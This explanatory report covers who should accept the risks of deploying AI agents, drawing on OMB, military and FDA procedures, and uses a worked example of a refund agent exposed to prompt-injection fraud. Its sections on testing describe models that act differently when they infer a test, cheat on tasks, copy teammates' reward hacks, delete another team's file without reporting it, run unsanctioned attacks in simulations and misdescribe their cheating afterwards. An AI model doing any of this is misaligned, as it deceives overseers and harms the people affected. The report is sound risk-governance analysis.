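The executive would either delay most of the agents or sign without reading. A support-desk manager with three agents would need only 24 hours a year. The manager would also know things that may be missing from the package, for example that refund claims double after Christmas and that temporary staff handle most of them.

But a manager sees only one part of the company. If 50 managers each accept an expected loss of $5,000 a month, the company has taken on $250,000 a month, and perhaps nobody has approved the total. Delegation therefore works only if someone senior also sets an overall limit and adds up what the managers have accepted.

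### The lowest appropriate level

OMB's policy memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to enable trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risks of AI uses. The stated aim is to act swiftly with sufficient guardrails. A footnote encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the outcome of the work, so the head of a benefits programme would be a more natural choice than the head of IT.

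The memorandum does not define "appropriate". It sets a minimum rank for each agency's Chief AI Officer, who in a large agency must be a senior executive or the equivalent, but none for the person who accepts the risk.

It requires more when AI is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The person accepting the risk must sign, and must receive the reviewer's comments when making the decision, so they can't later claim that nobody told them about a problem the reviewer raised. The reviewer can't block the decision.

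Agencies must follow other minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as monitoring it and giving people a chance to appeal when appropriate. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice, after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and may not delegate this responsibility to a more junior official. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the previous administration's waiver process but now explicitly requires agencies to disclose waivers publicly.

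This division of authority is sensible because an official who wants to launch an agent can accept a measured risk but cannot decide alone to skip the measurement. Small, short pilots do not have to follow all the minimum practices, but the Chief AI Officer must certify each one.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. In July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no later memo titled as an amendment or replacement, and agencies were still applying the policy in August.

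### Deciding which uses need a signature

M-25-21 requires the signature and the independent review only for high-impact AI, so a system's classification can matter more than the signer's rank. OMB presumes certain uses are high-impact, including decisions about federal employment, if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency official can still conclude that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, but must document the reasons and notify the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the conclusion at any time.

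In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring generally aren't high-impact. They include evaluating applicants and checking files before a job offer (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

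Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. An AI tool that summarises an applicant and recommends a decision will probably have a large effect on the outcome, yet it can still fall outside the minimum practices.

The objection seems right for a tool like the screening agent, which wrongly recommended rejecting 9% of qualified people returning to work. An official could correct those mistakes by reading every application in full, but one with 500 applications and a closing date will probably read the agent's summaries, and so base the decision partly on the output they are supposed to be checking. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats the same agent as high-risk.

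OPM's reading may be reasonable for agencies that actually carry out an independent review, but the official who wants the tool may also judge whether the review is independent. The Chief AI Officer can correct a convenient classification only after noticing it, and some agencies are poorly organised to do so. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB had given large agencies 90 days from April 2025 to convene such boards.

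### Two acceptances for one federal agent

An AI system needs an information security authorization to operate even if an official has accepted the risk of its use. Vought describes the two processes as separate, so one agent can need acceptance from both an authorizing official and the official responsible for the work.

Suppose a federal agency adapts the refund agent to read emailed claims for emergency grants after a flood and to pay the small ones. OMB lists deciding claims for critical benefits as a presumed high-impact use. The head of the grants programme would have to consider whether the agent wrongly refuses people who have lost their homes, and the authorizing official would consider whether a hostile email could make the agent disclose other people's claims.

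OMB's definition of risk from the use of AI broadly supports this split. It covers the efficacy, fairness and safety of decisions, but leaves out risks to the confidentiality of input data. Both officials seem responsible for fraud through hidden instructions, because the definition also covers deliberate manipulation of an AI system. That overlap could be useful, but each official might assume the other has dealt with the fraud.

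OMB provides no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two officials. Both keep their existing authority, so neither can overrule the other by accepting the risk.

| Authorizing official | Head of the grants programme | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | The agent runs, under both sets of conditions |
| Refuses | Accepts | The system cannot run |
| Accepts | Refuses | The agency cannot use the agent to decide claims, but can run the rest of the system |

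If one official allows payments up to $1,000 and the other only up to $500, the agent must keep payments to $500 or less to satisfy both. In Wang and Liu's terms, the agency has two responsibility anchors.

A lasting dispute would presumably go to the agency head. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) holds each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of software and hardware on the agency's network. The head could pay for a better safeguard, narrow the agent's job or assign the authorizing role to somebody else. Replacing an official who has refused to sign would be the worst of these options, because the successor would know which answer was expected.

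### The military's risk matrix

The US Defense Department does not require the same rank for every decision. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in weapons, equipment and software. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) contains the original text of this edition. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* lists Change 1, a revision dated 27 September 2023, as the current version, and the publication history in GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882* showed no newer edition in September 2026.

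The staff assessing a hazard first choose one of the four severity categories in *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012). A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss above $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost $1 million to $10 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. Anything smaller is negligible. Each category also has an equivalent level of environmental damage.

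The staff then choose a probability, and the matrix gives the level of risk.

| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
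| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that staff can assume it won't occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur.

A separate Defense Department policy determines who can accept each level of risk. According to *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), the program manager, who runs the project, accepts low and medium risks. Someone at the program executive officer's level accepts serious risks, and the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Air Force, accepts high risks. The January 2015 version of the policy used the same ranks.

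The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under this definition, the right person's signature makes a risk acceptable, so the choice of who signs matters a great deal, and van Lier and colleagues' distinction between an accepted risk and an acceptable one no longer applies.

The 2012 edition also dropped the term "residual mishap risk". Rodriguez gives two reasons. The old concept required acceptance at only one point, while a 2007 policy required it before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. The old concept also encouraged staff to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk further. If the retailer followed the 2007 policy, somebody would have to sign before a trial on real customers' emails and again before the full launch.

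### Agreement from the people exposed

The purchasing official cannot accept a serious or high risk until a "user representative" formally agrees. Except when a new system is being formally introduced, this representative is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a US Air Force presentation, explains that operators and maintainers need a way to block acceptance of a risk they find intolerable, because they, rather than the officials who buy the system, face the danger.

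The representative must be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, for instance a general if the official is a general. For a private company, this is probably the most useful detail in the procedure, because a privacy officer who reports to the head of operations may hesitate to refuse them, even if the written rules allow it.

According to Gill, the purchasing official can decline to accept the risk even with agreement, so acceptance requires two willing people.

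The protection has limits. The representative is a command with missions to carry out, and individual pilots and mechanics have no say. People who live under the flight path have no such representative. Commanders can also accept operational risks, which arise from how they use a system, without asking the purchasing officials.

A refusal doesn't necessarily stop a system already in use either. In the Air Force procedure that Forbes describes, if the acquisition executive or the user representative refuses to accept a high risk on an aircraft fleet, the commander of each command that flies the aircraft decides whether to ground its part of the fleet or accept the risk. One command could therefore keep flying while another stops, which may be reasonable when their missions differ in urgency, but the people exposed ultimately rely on their own commander's judgement.

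### The refund agent in the matrix

The military's dollar limits are too high for a retailer. Under them, even the worst month of refund fraud, at $30,000, would count as negligible. Suppose the retailer divides every limit by 100, so that a critical loss is between $10,000 and $100,000. Suppose also that the support-desk manager may accept low and medium risks, the head of operations serious risks, and the chief executive high risks.

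| Risk | Severity | Probability | Level | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fraudulent refund of $400 | Negligible | Frequent | Medium | Support-desk manager |
| A month of fraud at the daily ceiling, costing $30,000 | Critical | Occasional | Serious | Head of operations |
| The same attack with the finance check, costing under $5,000 | Marginal | Occasional | Medium | Support-desk manager |
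| A leaked address leads to a customer's death | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious | Head of operations |

One advantage of grading, shown in the first three rows, is that it gives the support-desk manager a reason to add a safeguard. Once the finance team checks refunds within two days and can remove the refund tool, the possible loss falls far enough for the manager to accept it. The board would first have to give the manager that authority, which it has so far delegated only to the head of operations.

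The row on customer records is much less reliable. The earlier estimate was that one email in ten million would lead to someone being stalked or attacked. Over five years, the retailer's agent would read 1.2 million emails, so the chance of at least one such case would be about 11%.

20,000 × 60 = 1,200,000 emails

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,200,000 ≈ 11%

That is unlikely but possible, so "remote" is a fair description of one retailer's share of the risk. But the software firm has sold the agent to 200 retailers and should expect about 24 cases among them in the same period. That makes the risk High for the firm, which would need its chief executive's signature to accept it.

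The matrix also puts a remote chance of a customer's death at the same level as a $30,000 loss. This is partly because the retailer divided the dollar amounts by 100 but left the injury levels unchanged, which makes a death equivalent to a loss of just over $100,000. The retailer should set the injury levels separately. It would also have to add a category for privacy, because the military tables would count a leak of 5,000 addresses that injured nobody only by the money it cost.

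A more general weakness is that whoever estimates the probability can also determine who signs. If the project team calls the fatal leak "improbable" instead of "remote", the level drops from Serious to Medium. The support-desk manager could then accept the risk, and nobody representing the customers would have to agree. Past accidents can help settle a dispute over how likely an aircraft part is to fail, but they are less help with hidden instructions, whose success rate can change suddenly.

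The retailer could apply the rule suggested earlier for makers and assume that an attack succeeds whenever an attacker controls how often it happens. Severity would then largely decide the rank. The $400 refund would stay at Medium. Open access to the customer records would become High and go to the chief executive, and a customer representative could refuse the risk.

The software firm's restricted lookup tool is a better solution. If it works, the retailer can mark the risk of disclosure through that tool as eliminated, and no one at any level has to accept that risk.

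### When senior officials are too slow

The Air Force found that a strict rule about rank could be unworkable in an emergency. The Defense Department's policy required someone to formally accept the risk before anyone was exposed to a known hazard. If engineers discovered a high risk in an aircraft that was already flying, the acquisition executive had to accept it immediately, with the user representative's agreement, or the whole fleet had to stop flying.

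Forbes describes a temporary arrangement that the Air Force introduced in September 2015. The program manager must notify the acquisition executive and the commander who represents the users within 24 hours. That notice automatically counts as interim acceptance of the risk, typically for several days, unless either of them objects. The manager uses the time to warn the units, look for quick ways to lower the risk and prepare a fuller request. The manager can also recommend grounding the aircraft. The executive must then decide whether to support grounding and tell the commanders within 24 hours.

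This avoids delay by treating silence as consent. For a few days, a more junior manager's notice is enough to keep the aircraft in use unless the senior officials object. The compromise is understandable because grounding a military fleet may itself be dangerous.

Most companies should reverse the default for an AI agent. If the retailer finds that a new hostile email gets past its filter, turning off the refund tool for three days costs about $1,500 in staff time. Leaving it on could cost up to $3,000 at the daily ceiling, and far more if the agent can also read customer records. The support-desk manager should be able to switch the tool off immediately without permission, but switching it back on would need the signature of whoever has authority to accept the new level of risk.

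An agent that schedules hospital staff or controls a power plant may be harder to stop safely. For such a system, the organisation should decide in advance who can approve a few more days of operation and what that person must do in the meantime.

### The pull of a delivery target

The person who understands the work best is often also responsible for finishing it on time. Suppose the support-desk manager has promised to halve response times by the end of December and can only do it with the agent. In the last week of November, a tester reports that 5% of hostile emails still succeed. Waiting a month for a better filter would save the company perhaps $400 in fraud, but the manager would miss the target.

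The manager might be right to launch, but would face the same pressure if the tester had found a route into the customer records, which would clearly justify a month's delay. A manager who wants to keep the promise can describe the leak as unlikely, call the launch a pilot or put off fixing the fault until January.

Moving the decision up to the head of operations helps if that person has other ways to meet the company's goals and can excuse the manager from the deadline. It doesn't help if the head of operations set the deadline or has already promised the savings to the board. Even a chief executive, who has the most power to resist a deadline, may face the strongest pressure to meet it after announcing the launch to investors.

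The independent review that OMB requires for high-impact AI partly addresses this problem. The reviewer has not spent months building the agent and can put an awkward finding in writing, which the signer must receive. But the reviewer works for the same agency and can't refuse the launch. The military's user representative can refuse to agree, has the same rank as the signer, and speaks for the people who would be hurt.

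The retailer can reasonably let the support-desk manager sign for the risk of refund fraud, up to a fixed loss limit, because the company bears the loss and the finance team will soon see whether the estimate was wrong. The manager benefits from a quick launch, so their bonus should fall if fraud rises.

If the retailer's privacy officer must also sign off on the risk of access to customer records, that officer should have no bonus tied to the launch and should be senior enough to tell the head of operations no.

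## Whether the signer knows enough, and how long a signature stays valid

A head of operations or privacy officer who is senior enough to refuse an agent still needs evidence of what it might do. Agent providers and model developers hold much of that evidence, and most of them publish little of it.

### What providers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what companies had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items.

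The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, the closest match to the refund agent. Among these, 66% of the safety items were missing, compared with 44% for chat products. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. A model's card can't show what happens once someone connects the model to a refund tool.

A missing item doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, because the researchers relied on public information and only four companies sent substantive comments. The retailer can ask its supplier for unpublished results before it buys, and should ask for the results themselves, not just confirmation that a test took place. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, has had an outside firm test its product's security but publishes neither the method nor the findings, so a signer can't tell from this how the agent did.

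### What the retailer can test for itself

The retailer can't inspect the model, but it can attack the complete agent in its own systems, which the developer can't do. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation is ready to run a particular agent, and recommends testing the whole system. In its invented example, a bank's assistant prepares bill payments for clients to approve. Testers change the payee after a client has approved a payment, and the bank's software must reject the altered payment. They also cut the connection just after a payment has gone through, and the software must check the payment's status instead of paying again.

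The retailer could try to send a refund to a different card, claim twice for one order, or push the day's refunds past $1,000. Each test has one right answer, which doesn't depend on the model, so a pass is strong evidence.

Tests with hostile emails give weaker evidence. Suppose the 5% success rate in the acceptance record came from 10 successes in 200 test emails. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. With 20 hostile emails a month and $400 lost per successful attack, the expected monthly loss could be anywhere from $190 to $720.

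20 × 2.4% × $400 ≈ $190

20 × 9% × $400 = $720

The head of operations could accept either figure. But the range says nothing about attacks that the tester didn't think of.

Cuneo and colleagues recommend that the organisation rate each safeguard as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or "not yet demonstrated". The last rating is useful because a company that has paid for a filter tends to assume it works before anyone has tried it with this agent.

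### Why good test results can mislead

A model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often generated remarks that it might be in a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

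An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs when its model infers that it is in a test, and in 10% otherwise. If the model infers a test in 90% of laboratory runs and 10% of real ones, the laboratory would measure a violation rate of 1.9%, while the retailer would see 9.1%.

90% × 1% + 10% × 10% = 1.9%

10% × 1% + 90% × 10% = 9.1%

Anthropic's statement means that a low rate in testing is weaker evidence than it looks, though it doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use. A short trial on real emails, with a low limit on refunds, would reduce the problem because the trial would differ little from ordinary work.

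Changing an agent's instructions can also change its behavior. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked whether they cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published answers. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, but for four models a warning made it more common. If the support-desk manager rewrites the refund agent's instructions, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

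An agent that behaves well alone may also behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which saw a teammate's attempt to cheat its way past an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that the check had accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Testing one refund agent therefore gives little evidence of how ten will behave when they learn from a shared record of past cases.

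Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off to find out what the model would attempt. Customers who use the model with those safeguards on should see fewer such attacks succeed.

### How much depends on the model

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It compares 20 models by how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

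In the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

1,000 × 0.8% = 8

1,000 × 62.8% = 628

The refund agent could cheat without an attacker. If it is told to clear the queue of complaints, it could approve doubtful claims, since customers stop writing once they are paid. The head of operations accepted only the risk of fraud through hidden instructions. If the software firm replaced the first model with the second, the signature would not cover the new model or this kind of cheating, which might be its most common fault.

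A signer who has accepted one model's risk still knows little about the risk of its replacement, even if both come from the same developer. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out within a week of each other. A newer model can also be less safe. The AI Security Institute found that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

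The retailer shouldn't expect 8 or 628 cases in its own work, though, because Gray Swan averaged the results over 25 scenarios it chose, and a support desk has a different mix of tasks. If only one email in 50 gave the refund agent an opportunity to cheat, and the measured rates held for those emails, there would be about 0.2 or 13 cases per 1,000 emails.

1,000 × 1/50 × 0.8% ≈ 0.2

1,000 × 1/50 × 62.8% ≈ 13

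The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. If that scenario resembled refund work, the relevant figure would be 20%.

Reports from real use don't yet provide a better number. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents and rates 3.4% as severe. But the complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. The test scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses, and a signer who sees a large difference in scores should ask for a test on the retailer's own cases.

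### Changes that should reopen the decision

Some existing rules treat a change as a reason to reassess. NIST's ongoing authorization lets events trigger a review, a change can make a deployer a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, and OMB's M-25-21 refers to a "significant modification". For the refund agent, seven kinds of change should reopen the decision.

| Change | Example at the retailer | What to examine again |
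|---|---|---|
| New model | The software firm switches to a cheaper one | Results for hostile emails and for ordinary refunds |
| New tool | The agent can issue gift vouchers | The most it could give away, and whether the daily ceiling applies |
| New data source | Someone connects the customer records | What a hostile email could extract, and whose consent is missing |
| New permission | The daily ceiling rises to $5,000 | The worst possible month |
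| New group of users | Temporary staff start to use the agent | Their training and what they can see |
| Incident | Confirmed fraud reaches $2,000 in thirty days | The cause, and whether the estimate was wrong |
| Less human checking | The finance team falls behind | The loss limit |

The last change is easy to miss because the agent itself stays the same. The head of operations accepted a loss of less than $5,000, assuming that no more than two days of refunds would be waiting to be checked. If the finance team falls ten days behind, the same calculation gives a loss of up to $13,000.

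$2,000 + $1,000 + 10 × $1,000 = $13,000

A change of model can be just as hard to notice. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's tool selects the underlying model automatically, so a customer might not know which one is answering its emails. The retailer's contract should require the software firm to use a named version of the model and give notice before changing it.

Cuneo and colleagues propose reassessing only what a change affects, so not every change requires a complete new review. In their example, when the bank adds a new source of bills, it repeats its checks on privacy, quality and hidden instructions. It can reuse its evidence about payments if the way the assistant makes them hasn't changed. They would also let someone narrow or suspend the agent's work as a protective measure, but would require a new decision for any expansion.

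### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, because they want to improve AI software after FDA has reviewed it. FDA therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the plan's three parts.

The maker begins by describing the changes it intends to make. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which discusses a related FDA draft for all kinds of medical device, says a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test.

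The second part is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change. In FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, the protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and carry out the update. The third part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

FDA reviews all this once. The maker can then introduce the changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly. A deviation from the plan or a change outside it still requires a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

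In an FDA example reported by Healthcare Dive, software raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient begins to deteriorate. The maker plans to retrain the model to produce fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. The maker collects data, retrains the model, and updates the device if tests show the promised improvement. FDA also recommends labelling that tells users the device's performance may change.

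The software firm could write a similar plan for the refund agent's filter, and the head of operations could approve it along with the agent. The firm might promise to install a new filter only if no more than 5 of 100 hostile test emails succeed. A filter that lets through 10% of hostile emails would pass this test only about 6% of the time. If the firm used 20 emails and allowed one success, the same filter would pass 39% of the time. Even the test with 100 emails would fail a filter that lets through exactly 5% about 38% of the time. A few hundred emails would tell good filters from bad ones more reliably, and the firm would have to keep adding new attacks so that it didn't train its filter to pass an old test.

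A plan of this kind works less well for replacing the model. The maker of the hospital alarm retrains its own software and knows what it is changing, but the software firm gets its new model from another company and can't describe how it differs from the old one. The firm can therefore specify the tests but not the change. A new model might pass every test for hostile emails and still approve many more doubtful claims than the old one did. The head of operations should therefore sign again for a new model, although the firm can run the tests beforehand to speed up that decision.

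### Approving a range of actions

The other way to avoid constant signatures is to approve what the agent may do, whatever software it runs on. Cuneo and colleagues call this approved range the Agent Operating Envelope. It lists the prohibited actions, the permitted actions and the approvals those need, within a stated set of accounts, data, tools and counterparties. It also limits quantities and how long the permission lasts, and specifies when the agent must refer a case to a person and when it loses its permission.

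They summarise the agent's independence on a scale from 0, where it only finds and presents information, to 4, where it coordinates broad tasks under supervision. At level 2 a person approves each consequential action, and at level 3 the agent can carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval. One agent can have different levels for different actions. For example, if an employee must approve refunds above $200 but smaller refunds go out without individual approval, the larger refunds are at level 2 and the smaller ones are at level 3.

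The signer has to consider everything the agent could do, including by combining permitted actions, such as looking up an order and sending an email. Cuneo and colleagues also separate three things that a company might confuse, none of which guarantees the others: the technical ability to support the agent, legal and organisational permission, and an accountable person's decision to accept the residual risk.

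Limits that software enforces, such as the $1,000 ceiling, hold whichever model the agent runs on. But an agent can still do a lot of damage inside its envelope. A model that wrongly paid out $900 every day would never reach the ceiling, and would cost the retailer $27,000 in a thirty-day month. Cuneo and colleagues therefore list a changed model as one reason for reassessment, even if the envelope stays the same.

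Neither approach has much evidence behind it for agents. AI-GRACE is a proposal not yet tested in practice, and FDA designed its change plans for devices with a defined medical purpose. But the two fit together well, because the envelope limits how bad the result of any change can be, and a change plan covers routine updates within the envelope.

### An expiry clause for the refund agent

The retailer's acceptance record already has an expiry date and a list of events that trigger a review. What it lacks is a rule for what happens to the agent in the meantime. The following clause would supply one:

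> This acceptance expires 90 days after signature. It ends sooner if anyone changes the model, adds a tool, data source or permission, or opens the agent to a new group of users. It also ends if confirmed fraud reaches $2,000 in any thirty days, or if any refund remains unchecked after two days. A new filter that passes the tests in the approved change plan does not end it. When the acceptance ends, the support-desk manager switches off the refund tool. The tool stays off until the head of operations signs a new acceptance.

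Under this clause, the agent can no longer pay refunds if nobody renews its approval. Without the clause, the retailer might leave an expired approval in place because everyone was busy. The agent can still answer questions about deliveries, and support staff can issue refunds by hand, though the retailer then loses roughly $500 a day in savings. That loss gives the head of operations good reason to read the renewal promptly without forcing them to sign it.

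Connecting the customer records would still need a signature from someone with authority over that risk.

### When renewal becomes a formality

Frequent renewal could easily make the signature worthless. If the software firm updates its filter every week and its model every month, and every update needs a two-hour review, the reviews for one agent would take 128 hours a year.

(52 + 12) × 2 hours = 128 hours

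A company with hundreds of agents probably won't pay for that many reviews, and will instead get signatures from people who haven't read the package. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and managers may well tire in the same way. The comparison is loose, because approving a command takes seconds and a renewal should take hours. But a manager who has signed 30 harmless renewals has little reason to expect trouble in the next one.

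This is a good argument against asking for a signature after every change, but it doesn't justify a signature that never expires, because the model, the attackers and the staff will change whether or not anyone reviews them. The retailer can use approved tests to check the weekly filter changes and have the head of operations review only new models, wider powers and incidents. With a new model every month, that means at least 12 reviews a year, taking at least 24 hours in total. If that is still too many, the retailer can keep each version of the model for longer.

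A signer is also more likely to read a renewal carefully if it starts with what has changed since the last one and what would justify a refusal. The company could test this by occasionally planting a serious fault in a package and seeing whether the signer notices. Some managers would resent the test, but a company that relies on their signatures ought to know whether they read what they sign.

### What monitoring would have to show

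A standing acceptance has no fixed renewal date and stays valid as long as monitoring shows that the risk remains within its limits. Cuneo and colleagues point out that an absence of reported problems counts as evidence only if the monitoring could have revealed a failure.

If the refund agent receives 20 hostile emails each month and 5% succeed, the chance of three months with no fraud is under 5%.

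0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

Three months with little or no confirmed fraud would therefore be mildly suspicious. The filter may have improved or the attackers may have gone elsewhere, but the finance team may also have stopped recognising fraud. The retailer can test the team by planting fake fraudulent refunds among the real ones. If the team catches 80% of them and confirms $400 of real fraud in a month, the true loss is probably closer to $500.

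$400 / 80% = $500

The UK AI Security Institute does something similar when it uses a language model to look for cheating in test records. It estimates how many cases the model misses by comparing the results with examples people found by hand, and it treats the counts as lower bounds.

The evidence also has to come from a source other than the agent. In the institute's tests, models that had cheated described what they had done as wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the refund agent reports that it paid a valid claim, the retailer should check that report against the payment system's record and the order history. Monitoring should also confirm that the model version and permissions still match the acceptance record, and that staff are still doing their checks on time.

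Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they examined either offered no monitoring of use or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit. A retailer with such an agent would have to keep its own records of use before it could justify a standing acceptance.

If those records are good, a standing acceptance is reasonable for refunds, because the loss is capped, the finance team sees most fraud within two days, and the support-desk manager can switch off the tool. A standing acceptance would not be reasonable for open access to customer records, however good the monitoring, because an alert would arrive only after a stranger had the address.

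## Who bears the loss when risk is passed to users

An up-to-date signature on the refund agent's acceptance record allows the retailer to run the agent, but it doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong. Nor does a user's click on "allow". A user who accepts a risk this way may still have a right to compensation from the provider, and someone who never clicked anything may have no claim.

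### Why careful companies can leave victims unpaid

Much accident law rests on negligence, under which people who harm others must pay if they failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times its size (L).

B < P × L

Suppose the refund agent has open access to the customer records, with a 10% chance each year of a leak that does $200,000 of harm. Restricting the lookup tool would cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. A second check would cost another $5,000 and cut the chance to 0.5%.

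(10% − 1%) × $200,000 = $18,000

(1% − 0.5%) × $200,000 = $1,000

A company is careless if it skips the first precaution, but it can reasonably skip the second. If the 1% chance then comes true, the customers bear the harm, because the company did everything this test requires. Negligence therefore tends to leave residual risk with whoever gets hurt. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm however careful it was.

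An acceptance record can help either side in a negligence case. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. The retailer wrote in its record that hostile emails will produce fraudulent refunds, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by one. But the record also documents the daily ceiling and the finance check, and a company without such a record would find it harder to show that it had taken care.

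### The EU's new product liability law

The EU is about to apply strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells one under its own name. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from either.

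A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the other products it will connect to, its ability to learn after sale and any cybersecurity requirements. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard with a language model. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

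Under another provision, a company can't reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party, such as a prompt injection attacker, also contributed to the damage. It can escape liability under a further provision if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence looks weak for prompt injection, which the NCSC and OpenAI have described publicly.

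The directive covers only certain losses, and only those of people, so a company can't claim its own losses under it.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Someone is injured, or suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| The agent deletes a wedding photographer's client files | No, because the data is professional |
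| The agent sends a consumer's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The refund agent pays the retailer's money to a fraudster | No, because the retailer is a company and the loss is financial |
| The agent reveals a customer's address and nothing further happens | No, because disclosure does not destroy or corrupt the data |

Article 15 bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person for covered losses. A clause making users responsible for everything an agent does would not stop the family from claiming for its photographs.

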